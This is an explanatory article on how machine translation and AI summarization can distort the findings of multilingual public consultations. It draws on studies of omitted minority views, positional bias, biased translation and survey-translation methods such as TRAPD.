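# How machine translation and AI summarization distort what deliberating publics appear to want

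## From what participants say to what a report says they want

Multilingual public input means asking people who speak different languages the same questions and combining their answers into one finding. Governments, AI companies and civic groups all do this, often about AI itself, and use software for much of the work. Machine translation software translates the questions and answers, and a human translator sometimes corrects the result. Language models, which are AI systems that read and write text, sort and summarize the answers and, in some projects, draft statements on behalf of the group. The processing chain is every step from the question to the published finding.

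Organizers turn to software mostly to handle large numbers of participants. Behrendt, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Enhancing Deliberation in Online Political Discussions and Participatory Processes*, write that when an online consultation attracts more posts than anyone can read, proposals repeat one another, participants add ideas without noticing anyone else's, and the authority that asked for input struggles to evaluate it. They also say automatic translation improves equality by letting more people into the discussion. Older methods are small and expensive. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, note that citizens' assemblies typically seat 50 to 200 people. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *2024 Annual Report* (2024), an in-person deliberative poll costs $1–2 million and a global assembly more than $10 million, while the group's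 own online pilot, with 1,200 participants in 68 countries and eight languages, cost 10 to 100 times less.

In October 2025 Canada's industry ministry, ISED, asked the public 26 questions about a national AI strategy and received more than 64,600 answers from over 11,300 participants, according to ISED's *Mobilisation au sujet de la prochaine stratégie du Canada en matière d'IA* (2026). For the study behind OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked chatbot responses and explained their choices, in their native language if they liked. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) documents a collective dialogue held between April and July 2024, in which more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders answered open questions online and voted on one another's answers.

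Some of this input feeds into AI systems. OpenAI used its study to revise the Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. Anthropic has written that its interviews with users in 70 languages, the basis of *What 81,000 people want from AI*, inform how it builds its model Claude. Zarinah Agnew, research director of the Collective Intelligence Project, describes using answers from its Global Dialogues, which reach people in over 70 countries, as the ground truth for testing models. An error in processing this input can therefore end up in the rules a chatbot is given or in the answers used to test it.

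### One comment, from question to theme

Suppose a consultation drafted in English asks, "Should schools use AI tools in class?" A mother in Porto answers, *Não sou contra a tecnologia, mas não quero IA na sala de aula enquanto a minha filha não souber escrever um texto sozinha* ("I'm not against technology, but I don't want AI in the classroom until my daughter can write a text on her own"). This example is invented, but most of the kinds of failure in it are real.

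Her answer already depends on a translation. The obvious Portuguese word for "should" here, *devem*, can also mean "must", so some readers will think the question is about compulsion and object to that. Machine translation can introduce worse errors. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, a 2026 paper, lists translation errors in exam questions used to test language models. In a Slovenian version, two different answer options were translated identically. Organizers can reduce these errors. Konya and colleagues drafted their questions in English, ran them through Google Translate and had native speakers refine the result. Prolific, the company that recruits participants for Global Dialogues, describes a similar mix of automated translation and human adaptation. OpenAI recruited only people who could read English, which avoids the problem but narrows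 the sample.

Next, software translates her answer. *Enquanto* on its own means "while", and a clumsy system might produce "I don't want AI in the classroom while my daughter doesn't know to write a text alone", which barely preserves her meaning. If the system drops the clause, her conditional objection becomes a flat refusal. *From Words to Worlds* (2026) identifies omission as one of seven error types in the translation of culturally loaded phrases, and found such errors systematically even in systems whose sentences looked good overall. Systems also add and substitute details. Among the exam questions, a French version turned a 14-year-old boy into a female patient, and a Danish one changed 200 acres to 200 hectares partway through a legal case. A reader without the English original would be unlikely to notice.

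Other participants then vote on the translated comment. *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (2025) reviews earlier research which found that clumsy wording puts readers off more than wrong meaning does. The mother's awkward but roughly accurate sentence may lose votes because of its grammar, while a fluent mistranslation would win votes for an opinion she never expressed. Many of the final votes are also estimates. Nobody can vote on a thousand comments, so Remesh, the platform that Konya and colleagues used, shows each participant a sample and infers the remaining votes statistically. Konya and colleagues then ranked comments partly by max-min agreement, which is the agreement rate in the group that agrees least, so a comment with 80% support in one group and 35% in another scores 35%. A wrong estimate for one group can therefore give a comment a low rank even if every other group supports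 it.

Sorting by theme often involves text embeddings. An embedding represents a text as a list of numbers, often hundreds of them, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. "Keep chatbots out of schools" and "I don't want AI in class" share no words but should get similar lists. *XTRA* (2025) describes the usual next step, in which a clustering program groups texts with similar embeddings, across languages if the embedding is good enough.

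It may not be. *Steering beyond Language* (2026) computed embeddings for matching sentences in several languages with LLaMA-2-7B, a small model from 2023. The texts clustered by language, and in 36.2% of comparisons the original sentence was closer to some other sentence than to its own translation. With an embedding like that, the mother's comment could be grouped with other Portuguese comments, whatever their subject. *Trilingual Topic Modeling of Sri Lankan Parliamentary Debates* (2026) got a much better result with a more suitable model, and most of its 30 broad themes mixed languages. The risk therefore depends on the model, and an organizer can check for it by looking at which languages each theme contains.

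A language model can also assign comments to categories directly. The mother's comment contains some goodwill towards technology, an objection, and a condition for lifting it. Anthropic's classifiers assigned each person's main wish to a single category but let one interview count towards several concerns. Under the single-category rule, most of what she wrote would be lost. Models also put some comments in the wrong category. ISED reported a success rate of at least 90% at this step, according to BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation*. At exactly 90%, about 6,460 of its 64,600 answers would be misclassified.

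### From ten thousand comments to one page

The simplest way to summarize a large collection of comments is to put them all into the model's input at once and ask for the main points. Big consultations used to be too long for a model's context window, the limit on how much text it can take in. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that the largest windows grew about a thousandfold between 2022 and 2025.

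A model can leave a comment out of its summary even when the comment fits in its context window. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, had five language models summarize 50 European Parliament debates containing 1,242 speeches. When summarizing a whole debate at once, every model except GPT-5 clearly represented some speakers worse because of when they spoke, and the two smallest models left out many speakers from the middle of the debate entirely. Instructing the models to give all speakers equal attention made no significant difference. If the mother's comment is number 5,212 of 10,000, the summary may represent it worse because of its position alone.

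The alternative is to summarize in batches and then summarize the summaries. Cunningham and colleagues had the models condense each speech separately, collect the issues, positions, arguments and proposals under their own headings, and then merge them. This substantially reduced the effect of speaking order. Tessler and colleagues imagine 1,000 residents at 100 virtual tables of ten, with a model merging the results ten tables at a time. Another advantage, in their view, is that people can inspect the intermediate texts.

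Summarizing in batches can also lose information, though. If 400 of 10,000 comments make the mother's point and are spread evenly over 100 batches, each batch contains four of them, few enough for a model to leave out. If it leaves them out every time, 400 people's comments are lost, though no single omission looks unreasonable. Proportions can be lost too, because once a batch summary reads "some parents objected", the next stage can't determine whether that was four parents or forty. Neither method protects rare opinions by itself. Enríquez and colleagues, who favour AI-assisted deliberation, concede that model-written summaries often under-represent minority views, and *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) found the same tendency in a test of 18 models on 3,000 opinions.

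Some projects go further and have a language model draft a group statement, a short text expressing what participants can agree on. (The Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system, writes many candidates and predicts how each participant would rank them.) In the Israeli–Palestinian dialogue, only comments with broad support across groups reached the drafting stage. The model was prompted to keep participants' own words and phrases, and native speakers reviewed the drafts. With less care, a model might draw on the mother's comment to write "Schools should introduce AI carefully and protect basic skills." She might well sign that statement, but it also favours introducing AI.

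The last step is the report, whose writers choose what to print. A sentence such as "Participants welcomed AI in schools, with safeguards" would now include her among those who welcomed it. Model-written text can also go straight into print. BetaKit's *Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start* quotes a passage in which ISED acknowledged that its report used model outputs "paraphrased or taken directly". OpenAI turned participants' rankings and explanations into proposed rules, and listed as one of the study's limitations that it had not checked the final proposals with them.

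### Distorted compared with what?

A published finding is distorted when it differs from a stated benchmark because of the processing chain rather than the participants. A claim of distortion cannot be tested without a benchmark, and people who argue about distortion often have different benchmarks in mind.

One benchmark is input fidelity, which is how closely an output matches the range and proportions of what participants said. Another is endorsement, which is whether participants approve of the output when they read it. The most demanding is the shared-language result, which is what the same people would have reached if they had all spoken one language.

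A statement can easily meet one of these standards and fail another. Imagine 100 participants, of whom 60 write that they want AI tools in class and 40 write that they object. A model drafts the statement "Decisions about AI in schools should put children's learning first", and 95 people approve. The statement does very well on endorsement but fails on input fidelity because it leaves out the disagreement. The summary "Sixty want AI tools in class and forty object" matches the comments exactly, though neither camp would adopt it as a statement of its own position. Now suppose that 15 of the 40 objected only because *devem* made them think of compulsion, and would otherwise have been in favour. In a shared language the split would have been 75 to 25, so the summary understates support by 15 percentage points even though it is faithful to every comment.

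Applying the benchmarks is harder than defining them. Cunningham and colleagues show this for input fidelity with a toy debate in which John wants to spend more money on doughnuts, Paul calls that a waste and Ringo prefers pastries. BERTScore, a common automatic measure of similarity in meaning, gave 0.72 to a summary that swapped John's and Paul's opinions and only 0.62 to a legitimate paraphrase. When the researchers scored each speaker separately, the paraphrase ranked higher, as it should, with 0.56 against 0.50 for the swapped version.

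The meaning of an endorsement depends on what people were asked to approve. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) asked participants whether they believed their contributions would "be used appropriately" in the final output. This measures trust in the process, which a person can have before seeing the finished text. Konya and colleagues had participants vote on the finished statements and counted only actual votes, with none inferred by AI. Each published statement won at least 84% agreement in every group.

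Researchers can't observe the shared-language result, so they have to approximate it. Cunningham and colleagues had models summarize each debate twice, once from the multilingual transcript and once from the official English translation. Both summaries were less accurate in representing speakers of languages with less text online. Parliament's translators often worked through an intermediate language, which may explain part of the loss, and the scoring tool is also weaker in those languages. Either way, it is doubtful that an official translation approximates a shared language well.

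### Errors that blur and errors that move

Suppose 400 of 1,000 comments on AI in schools are objections. If the processing chain misreads 40 objections as support and 40 supporting comments as objections, the count of objections is still 400. Such random error still obscures detail, for instance by making differences between countries look smaller than they are. If the chain instead misreads 80 objections as support and makes no mistakes the other way, the count falls to 320. Collecting ten times as many comments would not remove this directional error.

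Mistakes may not cancel even when the error rate is the same on both sides. If only 40 of the 1,000 object and the chain misreads one comment in ten on each side, it counts four objections as support and 96 supporting comments as objections, so the count of objections rises from 40 to 132. If the true share is *p* and the chain flips a fraction *e* of the comments on each side, the expected published share is *p* + *e*(1 − 2*p*), which is closer to 50% than the true share for any error rate below one half. An inaccurate classifier can therefore inflate the same minority view that a summarizer omits.

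Distortions can favour some political parties over others. *Assessing the Political Fairness of Multilingual LLMs* (2025), which covers 420 language pairs, found that machine translation of European Parliament speech can be biased towards a political party. In the summaries that Cunningham and colleagues studied, left-of-centre parties fared better, mainly because the models omitted less of what those parties' speakers had said.

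Distortion can also come from language alone, without any political slant. Tessler and colleagues warn that models may predict preferences less accurately for people who communicate most naturally in non-standard English or in another language. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 commenters write in Portuguese and 150 of them object, while 250 of the other 800 object. The true share of objectors is 40%. If the chain loses half the Portuguese comments at random, about 325 objections remain among 900 comments, and the published figure is 36%.

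## Four views of what AI translation and summarization do to public opinion

People who build, study and criticize these systems disagree about how much such errors matter. Some think an imperfect summary of many voices is better than a faithful record of a few. Others think fluent summaries make people appear to agree more than they do. A third view is that organizers can measure and repair the errors, and a fourth is that no rendering of an opinion is neutral. Several authors hold two of these views.

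### More people can take part

The argument for using AI starts with the people who are excluded without it. Enríquez and colleagues write that town halls and public hearings favour people with time, confidence and rhetorical skill, and shut out working parents, shift workers and non-native speakers. Written comment periods are open to everyone, but participants mostly state their own views without responding to anyone else's. Organizers therefore have to choose between serious deliberation among a few people and shallow participation by many.

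AI changes that choice mainly by lowering the cost of each additional participant. As a traditional forum grows, it needs more facilitators and more staff to read what participants write, whereas an AI-assisted forum mostly needs more computation. Enríquez and colleagues note that the price of running a model at a given quality has fallen roughly tenfold a year. Translation, text-to-speech and simplified language can then reach people whom the older formats exclude. In *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, Weinberg (2026) describes how Fort Collins, Colorado, used AI to analyse more than 4,000 long responses about a disputed land-use question. Weinberg thinks no city government could have done this before. Tessler and colleagues argue similarly that no human mediator could combine the opinions of a thousand people into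 one statement.

People can also face a language barrier in their own language. Sharoff (2026), in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, describes how institutions develop specialized ways of writing that outsiders struggle to read and feel unable to imitate. Researchers on iDem, an EU-funded project for people with intellectual disabilities, older people and migrants, judged that 92% to 96% of the sentences they examined in European Parliament and United Nations documents needed simplifying. Their system turns a sentence about "life expectancy at birth" into one about how long babies born in Scotland could expect to live. It also rounds 76.8 years to 77, which is harmless here but shows that even helpful rewriting changes content. Sharoff would also like models to turn participants' personal stories into structured arguments that officials take seriously.

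The argument for wider access doesn't require AI to be accurate all the time. Enríquez and colleagues say the evidence shows that AI tools can work in carefully designed settings, but does not show that they already work reliably elsewhere. They compare AI-assisted forums with what people would otherwise have, which is often no forum at all. By that comparison, a clumsy translation of the Porto mother's comment is better than an English-only consultation that leaves her out. But a translation that makes her appear to support AI in the classroom may be worse than nothing. The argument is therefore much stronger if the errors blur opinions than if they reverse them.

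### Would people join?

Wider access also depends on people being willing to take part, and the use of AI puts some of them off. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, ran a survey experiment in February 2025 with 1,850 people in Germany, drawn from an online panel with quotas to match the population on age, gender, region and education. Each respondent read six short descriptions of tasks in a public discussion, chosen at random from 12 that included summarizing contributions, aggregating opinions, checking facts and translating. Three assigned the task to AI and three to humans. After each description, respondents rated on a seven-point scale how interested they would be in joining such a session. They also rated the session's quality using five statements, such as "I trust this process."

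Willingness to join was on average 0.30 points lower when AI did the task (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.34), and rated quality was 0.29 points lower. Both differences are modest. Willingness ratings had a mean of 3.95 and a standard deviation of 1.98, so the drop in willingness was about 15% of a standard deviation.

The gap in willingness varied widely between people, however. Each extra point of perceived AI risk, also on a seven-point scale, widened it by 0.13 points. For someone average in other respects, the model implies a gap of about 0.56 points if their perceived risk is two points above average, and 0.04 if it is two points below. Income and education, by contrast, did not significantly predict willingness to take part in either kind of session. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch conclude that AI could add a new divide in participation, based on attitudes to AI.

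That would be a particular problem for consultations about AI. If the people most worried about AI stay away, their objections are missing before any software processes a comment. Even a perfectly faithful summary would omit them, and an audit that compared the summary with the comments would not detect the omission.

Respondents were also especially wary of AI in the tasks researchers consider most promising, such as summarizing contributions and aggregating opinions. They rated AI and human fact-checkers about the same. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch had not planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

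The survey measured interest in hypothetical sessions in one country. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch acknowledge that people who had used the Habermas Machine preferred it to human mediators, and that experience may make people more favourable. They reply that most people will decide whether to join from a description alone, as their respondents did. A more important limit for the access argument is that respondents compared AI with human facilitators, whereas Enríquez and colleagues often mean people who would otherwise have no forum. The survey doesn't show how many of those people would refuse one run by AI.

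### Fluent text can hide dissent

Mahajan (2026), in *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation*, argues that the usual checks on AI-written text don't detect when a summary leaves out participants' views. These checks cover only whether the model invented anything and whether each claim has a source. Suppose 70 of 100 commenters want AI training in schools and 30 object to AI in schools altogether. A summary that discusses only training can pass both checks, because every sentence reflects something participants wrote, even though it omits the 30 objectors. Mahajan calls the result manufactured consensus and considers it dangerous because it looks like participation. Mahajan also found that two official summaries of Canada's AI consultation represented participants worse than randomly chosen comments would have.

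Mahajan also proposes a reason why summaries would omit dissent in particular. A system meant to produce a coherent summary will favour views that fit together, and objections to the premise of a consultation fit badly with the rest. Governments already tend to run consultations in ways that favour their existing policies, so this kind of summary would strengthen that bias. The explanation is plausible, but measuring what a summary omits cannot establish why it was omitted.

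Critics of AI-written group statements make a related argument about agreement itself. In Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation*, the technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra objects that participants in the Habermas Machine experiments wrote and voted alone, without ever talking to one another. The researchers measured agreement with the statements. They did not measure whether opponents came to respect one another, so a successful statement might be only a form of words that both sides can accept while their dispute continues. Sætra calls this an illusion of consensus. (Tessler and colleagues partly answer the criticism by pointing out that participants often reported learning about other viewpoints.)

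Participants in those experiments also considered the AI's statements less biased than those of human mediators. Sætra sees a danger in this, because people who believe a text is neutral may examine it less carefully. If so, trust in the AI would raise approval of its statements but also make that approval less informative.

In *Towards Automating Deliberation*, Palomo Hernández looks at how the questions were chosen. A language model generated candidates from a small set of examples, and the designers removed those likely to provoke extremist or offensive responses. That precaution is reasonable in an experiment, but in a public consultation it would let a model and its designers set the agenda and keep some of the sharpest disagreements off it. Palomo Hernández also complains that the design overvalues agreement and leaves people with little to do except write and rate opinions.

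Some supporters of AI-assisted deliberation accept part of this. Enríquez and colleagues say that software that writes an agreement for people, rather than finding agreement in what they have written, risks taking over the public's role. Tessler and colleagues warn that aiming for approval in very large groups might produce short, bland statements. They add that a group statement can also record what the group disagrees about. Much of the criticism therefore concerns the goal designers give the software, which they could change.

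### Errors can be measured and repaired

Weinberg agrees with the critics about many of the faults. Summarization tools make people sound more united than they are, and when comments arrive in several languages, the tools often adopt the framing of majority-language speakers. Weinberg imagines a state that receives 15,000 comments on healthcare in English, Spanish and Mandarin. Many of the Spanish comments concern undocumented residents' access to care, but the summary files them under "access and affordability". It also presents a split over whether to fund rural clinics or urban hospitals as agreement on "expanding healthcare infrastructure". Neither the participants nor the organizers have a practical way to check for these distortions.

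Weinberg proposes creating standards, as governments have done for voting technology. Independent testers would check whether a tool preserves dissenting and rare comments about as well as human analysts do, and a tool that failed could not be used in public consultations. Participants could see how the organizers had categorized their comments, challenge mistakes, and review the draft summary before it went to decision-makers. Weinberg considers the main obstacles political and bureaucratic, because public bodies lack staff who can evaluate the tools and often waive their right to audit vendors. Weinberg does not expect standards to fix everything, since processing 50,000 comments in 48 hours leaves little time for careful review however good the software is.

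Researchers have begun to build the tests. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, for example, compares 18 models. Enríquez and colleagues belong in this group as well as among the supporters of wider access, because they call for benchmarks of deliberative quality and want participants to be able to flag misrepresentation.

Mahajan also holds two of the views. Besides making the charge of manufactured consensus, Mahajan offers a free tool, the Co-creation Provenance Lab, and says the aim is not to stop governments using AI. An organizer uploads the comments and a draft summary, sees which groups of comments the draft misses, revises it and measures again. Participants can check whether the summary reflects what they submitted.

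This seems to conflict with Mahajan's statement that the exclusion of dissent is not a calibration error that anyone could correct afterwards. Both claims can be true if models keep leaving out dissent but people can catch the omissions in each summary. Organizers would then need to audit every consultation, and one good result would not show that the next summary was safe.

Repair also requires agreement on what counts as an error. Mahajan mainly uses a coverage score, which measures how close in meaning a participant's text is to the nearest sentence of a summary. In Mahajan's example, a summary turns the comment that "AI will destroy the teaching profession" into "concerns about job displacement". The score would be only moderate, but Mahajan considers this legitimate generalization and treats a low score as a reason to investigate. Weinberg's healthcare example involves a very similar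 move from a specific complaint to a general category, and Weinberg counts it as a failure. Both favour measurement, but they might disagree about whether the summary preserved the comment about teaching. A score can't settle that without a prior decision about how much detail a summary should keep from each participant.

### No rendering is neutral

The remaining view is that people do not always have a finished opinion for software to translate. They form opinions partly through the language they use and partly by trying to make themselves understood. The main evidence comes from meetings with human interpreters.

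In *Translating democracy*, the sociologist Nicole Doerr (2012) compared multilingual planning meetings of the European Social Forum, a network of activist groups, with national meetings held in one language. She found the multilingual meetings no less inclusive. In the University of Copenhagen's *Translators contribute to democratic debate*, she says they actually worked better, which surprised her. Her explanation is that the translators also intervened on behalf of people whom the others were not hearing, a practice she calls political translation.

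In *Can democracy work in multiethnic multilingual social movements*, Doerr (2018) argues that some misunderstandings arise from differences in race, gender or class, and that neutral facilitators do not notice them. In *Review of Nicole Doerr, Political Translation*, Levine cites examples from Doerr's book in which leaders dismissed newcomers' concerns as irrelevant and saw translating for linguistic minorities, or speaking more slowly to them, as a nuisance.

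Doerr's research on human translators also suggests a problem for translation software. If a newcomer asks whether the next meeting will be accessible to her, the leaders can understand a perfect machine translation of her question and still ignore it. Instant translation may also remove the pauses in which somebody has to ask what a speaker meant. Sætra comes close to this view, arguing that much of the work of democracy happens through friction between people.

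Sharoff adds a linguistic reason to doubt that models can render what people say neutrally. The way people speak signals who they are, and language models learn from text without direct access to the intentions behind it. Yet Sharoff also hopes that models will widen access by turning personal stories into formal arguments. Such rewriting might get a person a hearing while removing the features that showed who was speaking.

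If this view is right, the shared-language result is an unreliable benchmark, because people might have formed different opinions if they had all spoken one language. This objection applies less to input fidelity, since a summary that leaves out a comment or reverses its meaning is wrong on any of these views.

One reply is that deliberation does not need a common language. forum.lu's *Multilingual Deliberative Democracy* cites the political theorist Alan Patten's argument that bilingual people, translators and interpreters can connect people who speak different languages. Verhasselt (2025), in *Deliberative Democracy Amidst the Tower of Babel*, found that two multilingual citizens' assemblies in Luxembourg came close to the ideals of deliberative democracy, although language affected them in complicated ways. Doerr could accept all of this, since she also claims that multilingual meetings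 can work very well, which is a separate question from whether the translation in them is neutral.

Political translators also take sides, which is a more serious difficulty. Someone has to decide who is going unheard, and speaking up for those people changes the balance of what participants said. Judged by input fidelity, that change would count as distortion. Political translation also needs a skilled person in the room, so it is hard to see how it would work for 10,000 written comments in 70 languages, which is when organizers most want to use AI.

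### What the disagreement turns on

Much of the dispute comes down to five questions that evidence can help answer.

- Does translation error have a direction? The case for wider access is much weaker if errors consistently favour certain languages or political positions.
- Do summaries drop minority opinions? Enríquez and colleagues, Mahajan and Weinberg all think they tend to. They differ on whether better design can largely prevent it or whether the pursuit of a coherent summary will keep producing it.
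- Does AI do worse than human staff? Weinberg's proposed standard uses human analysts as the yardstick, so it needs a measurement of how many rare opinions they preserve. Mahajan's comparison with random comments does not provide one.
- Does participants' approval cure the fault? Weinberg wants participants to review summaries before officials see them. Sætra's argument implies that they may approve too easily if they assume AI is neutral, and people who never joined can't object at all.
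- Can tests detect the distortion? Standards are of little use if they can't. Tests that compare comments with summaries may catch omissions, but the misunderstandings Doerr describes might leave no trace in either text.

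## Whether a translated question measures the same opinion

Translating a consultation's questions can change its result. If fewer people in Portugal than in Britain agree that schools should use AI, the reason may be the verb *devem*, which can mean "should" or "must". Survey researchers look for measurement equivalence, which means that people with the same opinion give the same answer whichever language version they read. They mostly study questions with fixed answer options, but comments in people's own words also depend on how they understood the question.

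### How wording shifts an answer

Researchers often describe a survey answer with a simple model:

answer = intercept + loading × opinion + noise

The opinion is what the researcher wants to know but can't observe directly. The loading is how much the answer changes when the opinion changes by one point. The intercept is the part of the answer that comes from the wording alone, so a change in the intercept raises or lowers everyone's answer by the same amount. Noise covers moods, slips and careless reading, which largely average out over many respondents.

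Suppose people in Britain and Portugal rate, from 0 to 10, how far they agree that schools should use AI tools in class. The average opinion is 5 and the loading is 1 in both countries. The English wording has an intercept of 0, so the average British answer is 5.0. The Portuguese wording sounds like compulsion and lowers every answer by 0.8, so the average there is 4.2. If answers roughly follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points, about 40% of Britons answer 6 or higher, but only 26% of the Portuguese do. A report would probably describe the British as much keener on AI in schools, although average opinion is the same in both countries.

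Surveying more people would not remove this directional error. With 1,000 people in each country, the gap is about nine times its standard error, so a significance test would rule out chance as the cause of the gap, but not the choice of verb.

A translation can also change the loading. Suppose the Portuguese answer labels are so mild that people use only the middle of the scale, which gives a loading of 0.5 and an intercept of 2.5. Someone whose opinion is 8 now answers 6.5, and someone whose opinion is 2 answers 3.5. The average stays at 5, so comparing averages does not reveal the change, even though the answers make a divided public look lukewarm.

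With a single question, researchers can't tell a difference in wording from a difference in opinion. If Portugal's average is 0.8 points lower, at 4.2, the public may be less favourable or the translation may use a bad verb. Asking several questions about the same opinion helps. If Portugal scores 0.1 points lower on one, the same on another and 0.9 points lower on a third, the third translation is the most likely cause. Formal tests check whether loadings are equal across languages (metric equivalence) and whether intercepts are equal too (scalar equivalence). Comparing averages between countries requires both.

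Such tests can miss an error that affects every question equally, like a badly translated answer scale. *Overview* (Mohler, Dorer and colleagues, 2016), a chapter of guidelines on translating surveys, describes surveys in China, Germany, Sweden and the United States that asked people to rate their own health. Translators had rendered the option "fair" inconsistently, which changed the distributions of answers and made the countries harder to compare. The chapter also reports that the World Values Survey changed some translations between rounds, so for some countries nobody could tell whether values had changed over time or only the wording had.

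In *Measurement Instruments in Cross National Surveys*, Behr (2016) recommends that researchers build in comparability while they design and translate a questionnaire, then test for it once they have the data. A consultation that asks one question once can design and translate it for comparability but can't test whether that worked.

### How survey teams translate a question

Survey researchers' standard procedure for translating questions is TRAPD (translation, review, adjudication, pretesting and documentation). *Using Machine Translation and Post-Editing in the TRAPD Approach* (Zavala-Rojas, Behr and colleagues, 2024) calls it the methodological gold standard and notes that the European Social Survey and the European Values Study use versions of it.

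Two people would translate the question about schools independently, one usually a professional translator and the other often a social scientist. One might write *devem* and the other the softer *deveriam*, and both would note their doubts. They would then meet a reviewer, compare the drafts and agree on a single version, which may be a new one. An adjudicator would settle any remaining disagreements and decide whether the text is ready for a pretest, in which a few people from the intended population try it out. If the text still used *devem*, a parent in the pretest might explain that she objected to schools being forced. The team would document its decisions throughout, so that the next round's translators know why it chose one verb over another.

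Mohler and colleagues value the two drafts partly because they show that a question can have more than one correct translation. The meeting also makes people say the wording aloud, which exposes phrases that look fine in print but nobody would use in conversation.

The pretest can find problems that the experts missed. In *The TRAPD approach as a method for questionnaire translation*, Walde and Völlm (2023) describe translating a British questionnaire for patients in forensic psychiatric hospitals into German. Their four translators included two psychiatrists and a pharmacist. They counted the pharmacist as the lay translator, who they hoped would keep the language simple. Interviews with nine patients still showed that the draft needed changes, and the researchers tested it again with eight more.

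Many researchers still rely on back-translation, in which another translator turns the translated questionnaire back into the original language and the researchers compare the two texts. The method appeals to people who can't read the target language, but the texts can match even when the translation is wrong. Walde and Völlm retell a case from a large European survey that asked about care services for both children and people needing long-term care. The German translator wrote *Pflegedienste*, and the back-translator returned "care services", so the English texts matched. But Germans use *Pflegedienst* only for care of the ill or elderly, so the word did not fit childcare.

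*Devem* could pass in the same way, because "should" is a good English translation of it. Back-translation compares two English texts, so it doesn't test what a Portuguese reader understands. It can also raise false alarms when the back-translator makes a mistake, and it rewards translators for staying close to the original wording even when a freer version would work better.

TRAPD's main drawback is the number of people it needs. Mohler and colleagues maintain that it costs no more than other methods, but they mostly have large international survey teams in mind. *Translating best practice into real practice* describes a project that translated an English sexual health survey into four Asian languages on a modest budget. The project couldn't pay its reviewers, so it struggled to find several for each language. The paper also reports that evidence on how much TRAPD improves the final questionnaire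 is still limited. A consultation in 70 languages would need 210 people even if one person in each language handled both review and adjudication. Organizers of such projects therefore have a reason to let software write at least one of the drafts.

### Thirty-two German versions of one questionnaire

In *The Influence of Translator Backgrounds and Machine Translation on Statistical Properties*, Tsai, Lechner and colleagues (2026) measured how translators' choices affect survey answers. They had 16 professional translators and 16 social scientists each translate the same English questionnaire into German. All 32 translated 25 questions from scratch and, for another 19, corrected a draft from the machine translation service DeepL wherever they saw fit, according to the European Survey Research Association's conference programme *Questionnaire translation in a changing world* (2025). About 250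 people then answered each version online, some 8,000 in all. Because similar groups of Germans answered every version, a large gap in answers between two versions suggests that the wording caused it.

The benchmark was the official published German translation. Tsai and colleagues expressed the gaps partly as Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the answers. In the classroom example, a gap of 0.8 points and a standard deviation of 2 give a *d* of 0.4.

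Average answers varied from one translation to another, sometimes substantially. Among the translations from scratch, those by social scientists were more likely to produce outlying results, so knowing the subject did not make up for a lack of translation training. Post-edited questions came closer to the official translation and differed less from one another. But both professional translators and social scientists left some DeepL errors uncorrected, and these errors systematically biased the answers.

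Both effects of post-editing arise because people who correct the same draft can all overlook the same mistake, whereas people who translate from scratch make different ones. Suppose the official wording gives an average answer of 5.0. Four translations from scratch might give 4.6, 5.3, 4.9 and 5.2, which are scattered but average 5.0. Four post-edited versions might give 4.4, 4.5, 4.4 and 4.5. These are all about half a point too low, but an organizer who saw only the post-edited results might take their close agreement as a sign of quality.

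Some of the spread between versions must be due to chance. If two versions with 250 respondents each worked identically, sampling alone would produce a *d* larger than about 0.18 one time in 20. The 32 versions and 44 questions give 1,408 comparisons with the official translation, so roughly 70 would exceed 0.18 by chance. But chance does not easily explain why the post-edited questions varied less, because the same groups of respondents answered both sets.

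A more serious problem is that the two sets contained different questions. If the 19 post-edited ones were easier to translate, they would have varied less anyway. The benchmark, the official German translation, may also favour post-editing, because DeepL may have been trained on its published wording or on similar questionnaires. A translation close to the official one may still not be equivalent to the English. The research team also surveyed people in the UK in English, but a gap between British and German answers can come from opinion as well as from translation. These problems do little to weaken the finding about uncorrected errors, which concerns many people working from the same machine draft.

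Most consultations use only one version of a question per language, so lower variation helps them by reducing the risk of an unusually bad translation. Konya and colleagues also had people correct machine-translated questions. The experiment suggests that this step is worthwhile, but that adding more editors of the same draft protects less than it seems to. Someone who translates the question without seeing the machine's version is more likely to notice that the machine misread it.

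Translation error can lean in one direction on a particular question, and that bias then remains after human correction. Tsai and colleagues did not find that these biases favour one political side when added up over many questions, which would be a much stronger claim.

### An earlier test inside the team procedure

Zavala-Rojas and colleagues had already tried post-editing within TRAPD, in September and October 2020. They chose 40 questions from the European Social Survey and the European Values Study, partly because some contained known translation problems, and split them into 268 segments. They formed three teams of three people for German and three for Russian. In each language, one team worked in the usual way from two human drafts, and the other two teams replaced one of those drafts with a post-edited machine translation. "Full" post-editing aimed at the quality of a human translation,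 while "light" post-editing only had to make the text accurate and understandable. After the review meetings, the researchers counted the errors left in each final text.

They concluded that quality was hardly distinguishable with and without machine translation, apart from a slightly higher error level in the German team with light post-editing. *Survey translation according to the team approach* (Behr, Dorer and colleagues, 2021) gives preliminary counts, which leave out spelling and punctuation.

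| Drafts the team started from | Errors in final German text | Errors in final Russian text |
|---|---|---|
| Two human translations | 31 | 44 |
| One human, one fully post-edited | 36 | 36 |
| One human, one lightly post-edited | 74 | 41 |

The German figure of 74 may be due to one translator rather than to light post-editing. That team mostly followed its professional translator's draft, which seems to have contained mistakes that the lightly edited version was not good enough to reveal. In Russian, the ordinary procedure did worst. With only one team in each cell, a translator's skill can easily affect the result more than the method does.

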